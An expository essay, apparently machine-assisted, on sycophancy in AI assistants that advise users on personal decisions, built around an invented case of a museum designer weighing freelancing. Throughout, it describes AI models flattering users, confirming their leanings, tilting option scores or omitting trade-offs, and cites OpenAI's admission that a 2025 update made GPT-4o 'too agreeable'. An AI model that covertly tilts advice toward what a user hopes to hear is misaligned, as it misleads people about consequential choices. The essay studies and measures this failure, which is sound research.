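# Asking users what they value and the risk of sycophantic advice

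## Why an adviser asks what you value

In AI research, sycophancy means agreeing with or approving of a user when the facts and the user's own values do not warrant it. Researchers study it mostly in AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. If an assistant goes along with a user's wrong date, anyone can look up the date and see the error. Advice about a person's own life can't be checked this way. An adviser has to find out what the person cares about before recommending anything, and the person's answers usually reveal which recommendation would please them.

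In an invented case, a woman who designs exhibitions for a city museum is thinking of giving up her permanent job, which comes with a pension, to freelance for galleries and trade fairs. She writes to an AI assistant about the committee meetings that take up her week, mentions a former colleague who went freelance and loves it, and asks whether she should resign. The assistant asks what matters most to her. She answers that independence does, along with being at home when her son gets back from school. She says security matters too, but she does not want to let fear decide. The assistant replies that for a person who puts independence first, leaving looks like the right move.

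That may be good advice. It may also be her own opinion, handed back to her with a reason attached.

### What the facts leave open

Facts matter a good deal to her question. The assistant could help her find out what galleries pay, how long her savings would last through a slow year and whether the museum ever takes people back. If no gallery within reach hires outside designers, there is no freelance work to leave for, and that could end the discussion. But even with all the facts, including a sound forecast of her income, the assistant could not determine whether setting her own hours is worth some lean years. A colleague with the same skills and the same forecast might sensibly stay at the museum, and neither woman would have made a mistake, because they care about different things, or about the same things to different degrees.

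A *value* is something a person holds to be important across situations, such as security or family. The designer cared about her son's afternoons long before she thought of resigning. The same value can count both for and against an option. Freelancing gets her home by four on most days but takes her away for whole weekends when a trade fair opens. The *weight* of a value is how much it counts relative to the others in a particular decision. Weights can change while the values stay the same, so security may matter little to her now and a great deal in the year the roof needs replacing. A list of values without weights is little help in choosing, because most people would put both independence and security on it. The designer and her colleague disagree almost entirely about the weights.

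A *leaning* is the option a person already favours before getting advice. The designer leans toward leaving. *Elicitation* means asking questions to find out what a person values and how much each value matters to them. The assistant did this briefly when it asked what mattered most.

An assistant seldom knows all of a user's intentions, values or circumstances, as OpenAI (2025) notes in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The assistant therefore has to weigh the risk of acting on too little information against the inconvenience of stopping to ask. A wrong guess about a pasta recipe does little harm, but a wrong guess about how much a stranger values a steady income could do much more.

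When the designer says "independence matters most", she gives the assistant a standard for comparing the museum with freelance work, but she also strongly hints at the reply she hopes for. She does the same when she complains about meetings, mentions a happy ex-colleague and remarks on fear. An adviser who wanted only to please her could well write the same reply as one who wanted only to apply her values.

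A match between a user's values and the option she leans toward is not suspicious in itself. People lean toward options partly because of what they value, so the two will often agree in someone who has thought about the decision. An adviser who habitually opposed people's leanings would often push them toward the option that serves them worse.

### How chatbots learn what pleases

An AI assistant has a particular reason to pick up the hint, because its training rests partly on human approval. Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, then train it further to answer people well. In part of this further training, people mark which of two answers they prefer, or users press a thumbs-up button, and answers of the approved kind become more likely. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so this training can favor answers that agree with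 them. Developers also use written principles and tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. But when the assistant advises the designer on whether to resign, nobody can yet check the answer, so it seems likely that approval has more room to shape the reply than it has in arithmetic.

In an August 2025 statement, *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI conceded that an update earlier that year had made the model "too agreeable", so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what would help. The company withdrew the update, changed how it used feedback, and set out to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether users liked an answer in the moment. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, uses the same episode, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, as an example of the gap between rules and behaviour. OpenAI's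 rules already discouraged sycophancy, and the company connected the failure with changes meant to make better use of what users told it. A developer's account of one faulty update cannot establish how approval shapes advice in general, but it does show that a published rule against flattery was not enough to prevent it.

Questions like the designer's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a random sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers, or roughly one in 65 of all the conversations sampled.

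Surveys that count people instead of conversations give much larger numbers. The Peak's newsletter item *ChatGPT is done giving you advice* cites a Leger poll in which 52% of Canadians said they relied on AI for financial guidance, 36% for health advice and 31% for legal help. Both sets of figures can be right, since a person may ask for guidance once among a hundred other requests. The poll figures are second-hand, though, and the item's headline repeats a false rumour that ChatGPT had stopped discussing medical and legal matters. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same despite online rumors* reports that OpenAI denied this and that the company's record of policy changes showed no such step.

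### OpenAI's rule for personal decisions

In August 2025, OpenAI announced a change for a different kind of question, high-stakes personal decisions. It gave the example of a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer", the company wrote, but should help the person think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. OpenAI said the new behaviour would follow soon. Resigning from a permanent job is not among the company's examples, but it seems to fit the description.

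The Model Spec of October 2025 gives an example of this. A user is no longer sure that she likes her partner and asks whether to end the relationship. One reply says yes, reasoning that merely asking the question shows the relationship is over. OpenAI marks this reply as a violation and notes that it "answers the question for the user". The reply also treats the user's leaning as proof that the leaning is correct, which OpenAI's note doesn't mention. In the approved reply, the assistant tells her that only she can decide and asks her to think back to when things began to change.

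The example is in a section that OpenAI places at root level, its highest rank, which no user or developer can override. The section also contains a broader instruction to help people find their own way without making their decisions for them. The rule against sycophancy is a lower-ranked default that a user or developer can set aside by explicit request.

OpenAI published a rewritten Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the rewrite as a response to models that now take more consequential actions and so need to understand human intentions and values beyond the literal instruction. The new text groups the rules under five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act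 for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

The passages that Mowshowitz quotes restate the 2025 position in more general terms. OpenAI warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. The model may bring up consequences the user has overlooked, or point out that the harder choice might serve the user's deeper commitments, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. Even if an assistant could tell from the designer's first message that she would probably resign in the end, it should not advise her as though she had already decided to. The passages do not ban answering outright, and the emphasis has moved from withholding the verdict to supporting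 the person's reflection. This evidence suggests that the policy remains in place in a broader form.

OpenAI's rewrite also has a new subsection on using past conversations, stored memories and other context to understand what people intend and prefer. Newsroom America reports that the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to take a side, and should not infer that they want this from what it thinks they would like to hear. The model therefore has to make a fine distinction between using the designer's messages to work out what she values, which it should do, and using the same messages to guess which answer she hopes for and supply it, which it should not.

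OpenAI acknowledged with the October release that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Earlier in the year, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, ran OpenAI's models through 596 short test conversations covering every part of the Spec that deals with text, and had another model grade the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scoring ignores how important each situation is and how often it comes up in real use. They also note that the prompts are few for so broad a document and describe simple everyday situations. A single percentage for the whole Spec is also a poor guide to how a model will respond to someone who half hopes to be told to resign.

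In its draft rules, *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, the research organisation Forethought says an AI adviser should disagree openly rather than hold back its opinion because, on this view, an adviser that merely validates what the user already thinks is no help. Under these rules, the adviser should state its opinion with a reason, more readily when the stakes are high, and then help with whatever the user chooses, since the decision is the user's.

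Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant gives no verdict, so it cannot give a flattering one. But its questions and lists of pros and cons can still favor one side. Even the approved reply in the break-up example asks when things started to change but not what is still good between the couple. It does also ask what else was going on at the time, which leaves room for a cause outside the relationship. An assistant could ask the designer five sympathetic questions about independence and none about the pension, and she would reach the flattering verdict herself. Under Forethought's approach, the assistant states its view, so she can argue with it, but if the assistant has learned to please, what it gives as its honest view may simply match hers.

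### When the agreement is earned

Anyone can test for sycophancy on factual questions by asking the same thing twice with opposite slants. OpenAI requires that the factual part of an answer stay the same however the user phrases the question, and that the assistant not change its position "solely to agree with the user". For subjective questions, the company asks only that the assistant state its assumptions and give a thoughtful rationale. The designer got the rationale "You put independence first". An adviser who followed her values would give that reason, but it would also be the most convenient excuse for one who had simply noticed what she wanted.

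When an assistant asks a user what she values and then agrees with her, a good way to judge the agreement is to consider what it would have told someone slightly different. Its tone and the reason it gives can't show whether the agreement was justified. A colleague of the designer might report the same values, with the same weights and in the same circumstances, but hope to hear that she should stay. Both women should get the same advice if it rests on their values, whereas an assistant that follows their leanings will tell each to do what she already wanted. A second test keeps the designer's wish to resign but changes her values so that her family's security comes first. If the assistant still finds that leaving suits her, its advice was not based on her values.

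A researcher can run thousands of such comparisons, but the designer sees only one reply in one conversation. The comparisons also assume that her stated values don't depend on what she wants to do. If she put independence first because she had already half decided to go, an assistant could apply her stated values faithfully, pass both tests, and still only repeat what she was already leaning towards.

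## When following a stated value becomes sycophancy

The two tests of the assistant's advice, one that changes the designer's leaning and one that changes her values, together give an exact definition. Let *w* be the weights she gives her values, *x* the facts about her options and *l* her leaning. The advice is then some function f(w, x, l).

Advice *respects her values* when a large enough change in her weights w, with the facts x unchanged, changes the recommendation. Advice *confirms her leaning* when it changes with her leaning l while w and x stay fixed, so that f(w, x, leave) differs from f(w, x, stay). A leaning can shape the advice even when the recommendation stays the same. For example, an assistant might recommend staying both to a woman who wants to stay and to one who wants to go, but mention four risks of freelancing to one woman and a single risk to the other.

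The definition leaves out motive, which is hard to establish for a language model even on questions of fact. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added a user's mistaken belief to multiple-choice questions. In some runs they told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases. An assistant can apparently follow a user's belief without any sign that it is trying to please whoever reads the answer.

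### The job decision as a weighted sum

The simplest way to turn weights into advice is to score each option out of 10 on how well it serves each value, multiply each score by the value's weight, and add up the results. The scores depend on the facts, so staying gets 9 for security because of the pension, and leaving gets 5 for family time because it frees afternoons but takes up weekends.

| Value | Score for staying | Score for leaving | Weight, security and independence equal | Weight, independence ahead |
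|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 9 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Independence | 4 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Family time | 6 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Total for staying** | | | **6.40** | **5.65** |
| **Total for leaving** | | | **5.40** | **6.15** |

Staying scores one point higher than leaving if security and independence count equally, but leaving scores half a point higher if independence counts for much more. The facts are the same in both columns, so an adviser is right to give different recommendations to two women with these different weights.

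If the weight on family time stays at 0.2 and the weight on security is s, the weight on independence is 0.8 − s. Staying then leads by 6s − 4(0.8 − s) + 0.2, or 10s − 3. The two options tie at s = 0.30, and below that the advice changes to leaving.

An adviser can respond both to the user's weights and to the option the user is leaning towards. Suppose an assistant works out the sum correctly, then adds 0.6 to whichever option the user favours. Its verdict will depend on the leaning only when the weight on security is between 0.24 and 0.36. At 0.40 it tells everyone to stay, however much they want to go, so it looks independent. A bias of this size changes the verdict only in close decisions, which are also the ones people are most likely to ask about.

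Real decisions can't always be modeled as a sum like this, which assumes that enough independence can make up for any loss of security. A woman with a mortgage may have a minimum income below which nothing else counts. The definition still holds in such cases, because it concerns only what the advice responds to.

### How the assistant can tilt the sum

So far the scores have stayed fixed. But the assistant usually supplies them, and it can reach the answer she would welcome without changing her weights. In the case where security and independence count equally, staying wins 6.4 to 5.4. If the assistant raises leaving's security score from 3 to 6, perhaps by remarking that designers with her contacts seldom go long without work, leaving wins 6.6 to 6.4. Any security score above 5.5 would make leaving win. She would see her own priorities applied faithfully and have no obvious reason to object.

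Omitting a value can have the same effect. If the assistant never mentions security and divides that value's weight proportionally between the other two, the option of leaving wins by 7.0 to 4.7.

A score of 6 might be defensible, but it becomes confirmation of the user's leaning if the assistant would have given a 3 to a colleague in the same position who hoped to stay. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) describe a category of sycophancy in which a model favours a user's leaning through framing, hedging, selective evidence or omitted alternatives, without openly endorsing it. They found this hidden kind in 16 of the 70 papers they reviewed, while 44 covered open agreement on checkable claims. Yet the 106 experts they surveyed rated hidden and open support for a user's position as about equally sycophantic. Ye and colleagues noted in May 2026 that neither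 OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules clearly addressed the hidden kind.

A model can give bad advice on a question of value by leaving out a trade-off, even when it isn't confirming the user's leaning. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on twenty choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. With a neutral memory about the user, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With a stored preference for short answers, Gemini did so in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%. The models left out the trade-off because the user had once asked for brevity, and would presumably have done the same for someone leaning the other way.

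### Hard cases

Suppose the designer weights security and independence equally, staying scores a full point higher than leaving, and she still wants to leave. Her preference may be evidence that the list of values is incomplete. Perhaps she wants to make exhibitions under her own name, and a single question about what matters most didn't reveal this. If staying scores 3 on authorship, leaving scores 9, and authorship gets a weight of 0.2, with the other weights shrinking in proportion, leaving wins 6.12 to 5.72.

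An assistant that ignored her leaning would miss this. The definition lets the assistant treat the leaning as a reason to ask another question, but not as a reason to credit leaving with a value she has never confirmed. Once she has named authorship and said how much it matters, it belongs in w, and the leaning should have no further effect on the advice. A less visible mistake is to look for missing values only when the sum goes against her leaning and stop as soon as the two agree, which will usually lead back to the option she already favored. To avoid this, the assistant would have to search just as hard when a user's sum already matched her hopes.

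Sometimes a stated "value" only restates the choice. If the designer says "I value getting out", leaving scores 10 and staying 0 whatever the facts are. Even at a weight of 0.1, this turns a full-point lead for staying into a lead of 5.86 to 5.76 for leaving. But a value has to matter across situations, and getting out of the museum matters only to this decision. The assistant should treat the remark as part of l and find out what getting out would give her. If the answer is fewer committee meetings, that is independence, which is already in the sum. If it is escape from one difficult manager, that is a fact about her present job, and a move to another department might solve the problem.

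Sometimes the user's leaning is right. With independence at 0.55, leaving wins, so an assistant that agrees with everybody will give the designer the correct advice. It is no accident that she leans toward the option her values favor, but the assistant is right by accident, because it would have told her to stay if she had hoped to. Its reply isn't sycophantic, since her values warrant it, but the assistant still reached it by confirming her leaning.

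Shapira and colleagues apply a similar standard to factual questions. They judge a change of answer by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found that some models moved too little when they received new evidence, and that a user's opinion then happened to push them closer to the answer their own stated probabilities implied. They call this being right for the wrong reason. By the same logic, a happy first year as a freelancer wouldn't show that an adviser who had merely agreed gave good advice.

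### Counting the leaning twice

The most troublesome case is when the designer's leaning has already shaped the weights she reports, as research on choice suggests it can. Suppose she would have weighted security and independence at 0.40 each before she thought of resigning, and wanting to leave has moved security to 0.32 and independence to 0.48. Staying still wins on these weights, 6.0 to 5.8. If the assistant then counts her obvious wish to leave as a further consideration worth half a point, leaving wins 6.3 to 6.0.

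With her earlier weights and the same half point, staying would still have scored higher, 6.4 to 5.9. Neither the shift in her weights nor the half point could have reversed the advice alone, but together they do, and both come from the same wish.

Probability theory has a standard account of this mistake. Let H be the hypothesis that leaving suits her, W her reported weights and L her leaning. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, can be written in odds:

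odds(H given W and L) = odds(H) × [P(W | H) / P(W | not H)] × [P(L | H, W) / P(L | not H, W)]

The last bracket is how much evidence the leaning adds for someone who already knows the weights. An assistant that double-counts uses P(L | H) / P(L | not H) instead, which treats the leaning and the weights as independent evidence. If her leaning can be inferred with certainty from her weights, the bracket equals 1 and the leaning adds nothing.

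Leaving l out of the calculation prevents the leaning from being counted a second time, but the leaning can still affect the weights. Suppose her wish to go had moved the weights all the way to 0.25 and 0.55. An assistant that applied those weights exactly and gave the leaning no credit would recommend leaving, even though her earlier weights favour staying. It would also pass the test in the definition, because that test holds w fixed. A researcher who wanted to know whether the leaning decided the advice would have to change the leaning before the assistant asked about values, then compare the final recommendations.

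However, the earlier weights may not be her real ones. Thinking seriously about leaving may have taught her that she cares more about independence than she had realised. The arithmetic would be the same if it had distorted her values instead.

### Definitions based on mirroring

How researchers define sycophancy can change which models appear most sycophantic. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether models give way when users dispute facts, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT, which uses personal advice, ranked it the least sycophantic.

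*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as excessive mirroring. In *agreement sycophancy*, a model mirrors the user's positive self-image by being too agreeable or flattering. In *perspective sycophancy*, it mirrors the user's viewpoint. Praise for the designer's courage would fall under agreement sycophancy. Perspective sycophancy is harder to apply to her, because any advice that uses her weights adopts her perspective, as it should. Such advice is sycophantic only if the mirroring is excessive, and Jain and colleagues accept that this depends on a normative judgment.

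In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) add "uncritically" as an alternative to "excessively" and allow that a sycophantic reply may be factually accurate. That allowance fits the museum case well, since every sentence of a tilted reply could be true. "Uncritically" fits less well, because an assistant could examine the designer's reasons at length and still tilt the scores, or accept her weights without question and give exactly the advice they support.

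*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that remember their users, includes a category called value-level sycophancy. Questions in this category contain exaggerated value claims that invite agreement, and an assistant earns the top score by resisting them completely. That standard may suit exaggerated claims, but an assistant that completely resisted the designer's regard for independence would be useless to her.

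*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT and defines sycophancy as excessive preservation of a person's "face", the self-image they want to keep up in front of others. On open-ended personal questions, models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for human advisers. This gap shows that models are unusually accommodating, but the human answer is not necessarily right, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. ELEPHANT also counts emotional validation as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects to this, and reports that deliberately cold replies passed ELEPHANT's checks while most of them failed a separate check for suitable validation. A model can tell the designer that her decision sounds hard without changing the calculation.

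A later form of ELEPHANT comes much closer to varying l. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes its measure of moral sycophancy, in which a model is given the same conflict from each side and fails if it tells both people they are in the right. The test doesn't require knowing who was right, because the two verdicts contradict each other. But it does require that one moral standard apply to both parties, and two designers with different weights can both be told what they hoped to hear and both be well advised.

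### Definitions based on warrant

Other researchers ask whether the agreement was warranted. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) broadly defines sycophancy as unwarranted agreement, but its experiments use active affirmation of the user's views, whether or not it is warranted. This substitution is understandable because sycophancy "is hard to measure when there is no right answer to violate", as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) puts it. The scale has people or models rate replies, but a rater who sees only the reply to the designer can't tell what reply her colleague would have received.

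*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning that a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The study's grader first labels the user's claim, and the labels include one for claims that rest on values and one for personal experiences that nobody else can verify. "Independence matters most to me" would therefore not count as an error to correct. But the labels apply only to claims, and the risk for the designer is that the assistant goes wrong when it turns her claim into a recommendation. It could respect the value and still get the security score wrong in her favour.

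Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) do cover that step in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They set three conditions: the user gives a cue, the model shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy, independent reasoning or appropriate correction. They check the last condition by asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. If the designer weights security and independence equally, such an adviser would tell her to stay, so a reply urging her to leave meets all three conditions. The test works for a question of value as long as the imagined adviser knows her weights. It works less well near the tipping point, where honest advisers could disagree. When the user happens to be right, it would also pass the assistant that agrees with everyone.

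Some American legislators define sycophancy by its effects instead. A California bill, SB 1119, defines excessive sycophancy as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". That plainly covers decisions like the designer's, but as Ye and colleagues observe, it doesn't identify which behaviours have this effect.

### Measures of excess movement

The closest relatives of the f(w, x, l) definition measure how far a model moves toward the user and subtract the movement that the evidence justifies. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: with some evidence alone, with the evidence and a third party's opinion, and with the evidence and the user's opinion. Their measure of the user's special pull is the difference in log-odds between the last two:

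excess = log[p(user) / (1 − p(user))] − log[p(third party) / (1 − p(third party))]

For GPT-4o-mini, the excess was 0.075 in one version of the test, enough to move a probability of 50% to about 52%. For a very small Llama model, it was 1.16, enough to move it to about 76%. The method doesn't require a right answer, and Atwell and colleagues used it on moral judgments as well as on forecasts of how conversations would end.

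However, the third-party control doesn't work in the designer's case. Her own view that she should leave is better evidence about what suits her than a stranger's, since she knows things about her priorities that she may not have said. A sensible adviser would therefore shift further toward her view than toward the stranger's, and the formula would count the difference as sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues also compare each model's answer with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated probabilities, but that calculation leaves out the user's opinion. Ye and colleagues list the choice of a rational baseline as an open question for this approach.

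Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, estimate a slope. They write up to 32 prompts about the same factual claim, from sceptical to credulous, and fit

logit(c) = α + β · logit(v) + error

where v is the belief the prompt expresses, c is the belief the reply expresses, and logit(p) is the log-odds of p. The score is β averaged over the claims and multiplied by 100, so a score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In ordinary conversation the leading models ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. This is very nearly a measure of how advice changes with l while x stays fixed, and Botas and colleagues protect the second half by discarding prompts that contain new evidence. On a question of value that filter would discard too much. "I care more about independence than a pension" is new evidence about which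 job suits the speaker.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, applied the idea to personal decisions. Parikh gave 106 models 20 choices between two defensible options, including job offers and renting or buying, and tested each option as the user's favourite so that the models' own preferences cancelled out. When the user said they had already chosen an option and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Most models that resisted a leading "right?" still agreed at least as often as usual with a user who was only "leaning toward" an option.

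These prompts vary l and hold x fixed, but contain no w. Without other information about a person's values, a model could reasonably treat a stated preference as evidence of them, so some of the 24 points may be sensible inference. But inference is unlikely to explain all 24. "I've settled on it" and "it's the better choice, right?" reveal much the same preference, yet many recent models agreed more after the first and less after the second. If the models were treating both as evidence of the person's values, their agreement should have shifted in the same direction.

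All three measures could handle a question of value if researchers put the user's weights in the prompt and kept them fixed while changing the user's leaning. They would also have to change the weights to test the other half of the definition. Shapira and colleagues found that models that deferred less to users also tended to ignore reliable sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. They studied factual questions and found no consistent sign that social sycophancy works by the same mechanism. But if the pattern extends beyond factual questions, an assistant trained to disregard what the designer wants could also become less responsive to what she says she values.

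## Why reported values already favour the option a person leans toward

A researcher can write a user's weights into a prompt and keep them fixed, but the designer has to come up with hers when the assistant asks. By then she already wants to leave the museum. She may answer honestly, but people often work out such answers on the spot, and the option they favour at that moment can affect what they say matters to them.

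### Building the answer on the spot

Standard theories of rational choice assume that people have a settled order of preferences and consult it when they choose. Their preferences should then stay the same no matter how someone describes the options or asks about them, a principle that Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls invariance. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had already found people violating it. Many of their participants chose a bet with a good chance of a small win over a long shot at a bigger one, then put a higher price on the long shot. An interviewer could get either answer about which bet they preferred, depending on whether he asked them to choose or to name a price.

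A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering or deciding. Bettman and colleagues (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice*, trace this to limited mental capacity. People often have no well-defined preference to report, so they put one together using whatever strategy suits the task. Fischhoff (1991), in *Value Elicitation*, describes a range of possibilities, from people who already have an opinion on almost anything an interviewer might ask to people who have only a few basic values and must derive each specific answer from them.

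The designer is probably somewhere in between. She has long cared about her son's afternoons, but she may never have had to decide how much of a pension she would give up to set her own hours. In the weighted sum, she already has her values but constructs at least some of the weights. If she set those weights without thinking about either job, they might be rough, but there would be no reason for them to favour leaving. In practice, she sets them while comparing the two jobs, when she already leans toward one.

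### How an early lead changes the reading of facts

Psychologists first measured this effect in how people read facts. People tend to read new information as favouring the option they already lean toward, which is called *predecisional distortion*. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) studied it by having people choose between two restaurants.

In experiments of this kind, participants learn about two unfamiliar options one feature at a time. After each feature, they rate on a nine-point scale which option it favours, with 5 as neutral, and say which option is now ahead. A control group rates the same features without being able to form a favourite, for instance because the names of the options change with every item. The researchers then calculate, for each rating,

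distortion = s × (r − c)

where r is the participant's rating, c is the control group's average for the same feature, and s is +1 if the participant's current leader is at the top of the scale and −1 if it is at the bottom. Suppose the control group gives the parking an average of 5.2. A participant who rates it 6 has a distortion of 0.8 if the restaurant at the top of the scale is ahead, and of −0.8 if the other one is. If early favourites had no influence on later ratings, the scores should average out at about zero.

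Russo and colleagues found that people distorted information in favour of the option they preferred, both when they had been given a reason to prefer it beforehand and when the preference developed along the way. Russo, Meloy and Medvec (1998), in *Predecisional distortion of product information*, found this distortion even when participants didn't have to make a choice. When strong evidence put the other brand ahead, the distortion shifted to favour that brand.

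Psychologists had long known that people play up an option after choosing it, and they usually explain this as a way to reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. In the 1998 experiments, the distortion before a choice was roughly twice as large as the distortion after it. An adviser who asks the designer about her values before she has committed herself may therefore still be asking too late.

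The size of the shift varies widely between studies. Carlson and Pearo (2004) measured an average of 0.43 points among graduate students and university staff choosing between two real wines. Russo, Meloy and Wilks (2000) measured 1.37 among professional salespeople choosing between two hypothetical restaurants. The neutral midpoint is four points from either end of the scale, so these shifts cover about a tenth and a third of that distance.

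People's tastes can't be the whole explanation for such ratings, according to *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015), a review of the research. Taste could explain why someone who likes quiet places tends to prefer the quiet restaurant early on and also gives it credit for later features that suit a quiet evening. But when researchers randomly varied the order of the information, so that chance decided which option took the lead, people still rated later information as favouring the leader. People have also rated features that were identical for both options, such as two apartments with the same "tasteful, newly renovated interiors", as favouring the one they already preferred.

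This can decide a close case, as in this invented example. Suppose an impartial reader would rate four facts about freelancing 7, 6, 4 and 3, where 9 strongly favours leaving, 5 is neutral and 1 strongly favours staying. These ratings cancel out. But suppose the designer shifts each rating after the first by half a point toward whichever option is ahead. If she hears the facts in that order, she rates them 7, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.5, and leaving ends up 1.5 points ahead. If she hears them in reverse, staying ends up ahead by the same amount. Hearing from her happy ex-colleague before she looked up what galleries pay could therefore matter a lot.

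In experiments, changing the order of information typically shifts the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, according to DeKay. Studies of physicians are an exception. They found either no advantage for early information or an advantage for late information, possibly because of how the researchers spaced their questions. Paying people to be accurate doesn't remove the distortion, which can lead them to choose an option they otherwise judge to be worse. People who choose the worse option are as confident as those who choose the better one, and whether people think they were biased is unrelated to how biased they were.

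The designer asked only whether to resign, and may not have been comparing two jobs feature by feature. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, found in three experiments that a first impression, good or bad, biased how people judged later information even when they had nothing to compare. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* found, across three studies, no tendency to seek out favourable information before a choice, but people did judge the information they had in favour of the option they preferred. If that holds for the designer, she could get a fair list of pros and cons from the assistant and still judge it in favour of the option she prefers.

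### When the weights move as well

If the designer learns that her savings would last eight months, her wish to leave may make that seem reassuring rather than worrying, which raises the security score for freelancing. She could also accept that eight months is not long but decide that security matters less to her than she thought, which lowers its weight. Either change favours leaving. An assistant can check her reading of the eight months against her rent and likely income, because it is a judgment about a particular fact, but it has no comparable way to check the weight.

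Bond and colleagues treat biased weighting and biased interpretation as separate explanations of why early information has too much influence. Most experiments on predecisional distortion measure only interpretation. In *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004) measured both, using job offers.

Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles, rated how desirable various features of a job would be, and how much weight they would give to the commute, office, salary and holidays, before they knew of any offers. They then read two offers. Splendor had a short commute and a private office, while Bonnie's Best had better pay and more holiday. The researchers also placed one company in a fun part of town and the other in a dull industrial area. When Splendor had the good location, 92% of the students chose it, and when it had the bad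 one, 72% chose Bonnie's Best.

After choosing, the students rated the original features again. Their desirability ratings had shifted in favour of the job they picked, and so had the weights they gave to commute, office and holidays, though not to salary. A lively neighbourhood is a good reason to take a job but not to care more about having a private office. Simon and colleagues explain the change by *constraint satisfaction*. Liking the features raises the evaluation of a job, and the higher evaluation raises the liking for its features, until these judgements fit together and one job is clearly ahead.

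These ratings came after the choice, so they could have been justifications for it. In a second experiment, another 80 students heard that a corporation might buy one of the two companies and cancel its vacancies, so they should hold off deciding. They rated the features during this wait, before saying which way they were leaning, so that stating a preference could not cause the shift. The ratings were combined into an index that multiplied desirability by weight, with negative numbers favouring Bonnie's Best. Among students who went on to choose that company, the index moved from −0.11 before the offers to −0.23 during the wait and −0.27 after choosing. Among those who chose Splendor, it hardly moved during the wait, from 0.07 to 0.08, and reached 0.11 afterwards.

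The evidence for a shift before commitment therefore comes mostly from one of the two groups. The results for weights alone were weaker still. The weight on commuting shifted reliably, the weight on the office narrowly missed the usual statistical threshold, and the weights on salary and holidays showed no reliable change. The wording is also a problem, because the later questions named the company, as in "At Bonnie's Best, you will be given a medium sized cubicle", and a student might mind a cubicle less when thinking of the salary that comes with it. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) acknowledge this in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, but argue that it can't easily explain why ratings of all the features moved in the predicted direction.

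*Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports a well-known hiring experiment in which evaluators seemed to change only how much weight they gave to applicants' strengths. They judged applicants for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. They saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same description, but considered those strengths more important for the job when the man had them. An evaluator who did this could sincerely claim to have picked the applicant who best met the criteria, and those who shifted their criteria most readily tended to think of themselves as objective.

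The result has not held up well. A much larger replication about fifteen years later found that the applicant's gender had no overall effect on the criteria, and that male evaluators preferred the woman. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favour of women. Attitudes may have changed between the studies, and people who had taken part in similar studies before were more likely to favour the female applicant, perhaps to avoid looking sexist. Criteria that shift towards the favoured candidate, whether male or female, would fit the general idea, but a pattern in one subgroup is weak support for it. The evidence that a leaning changes how much weight people give each criterion comes mainly from the job-offer research, and it is weaker than the evidence that a leaning changes how people interpret information.

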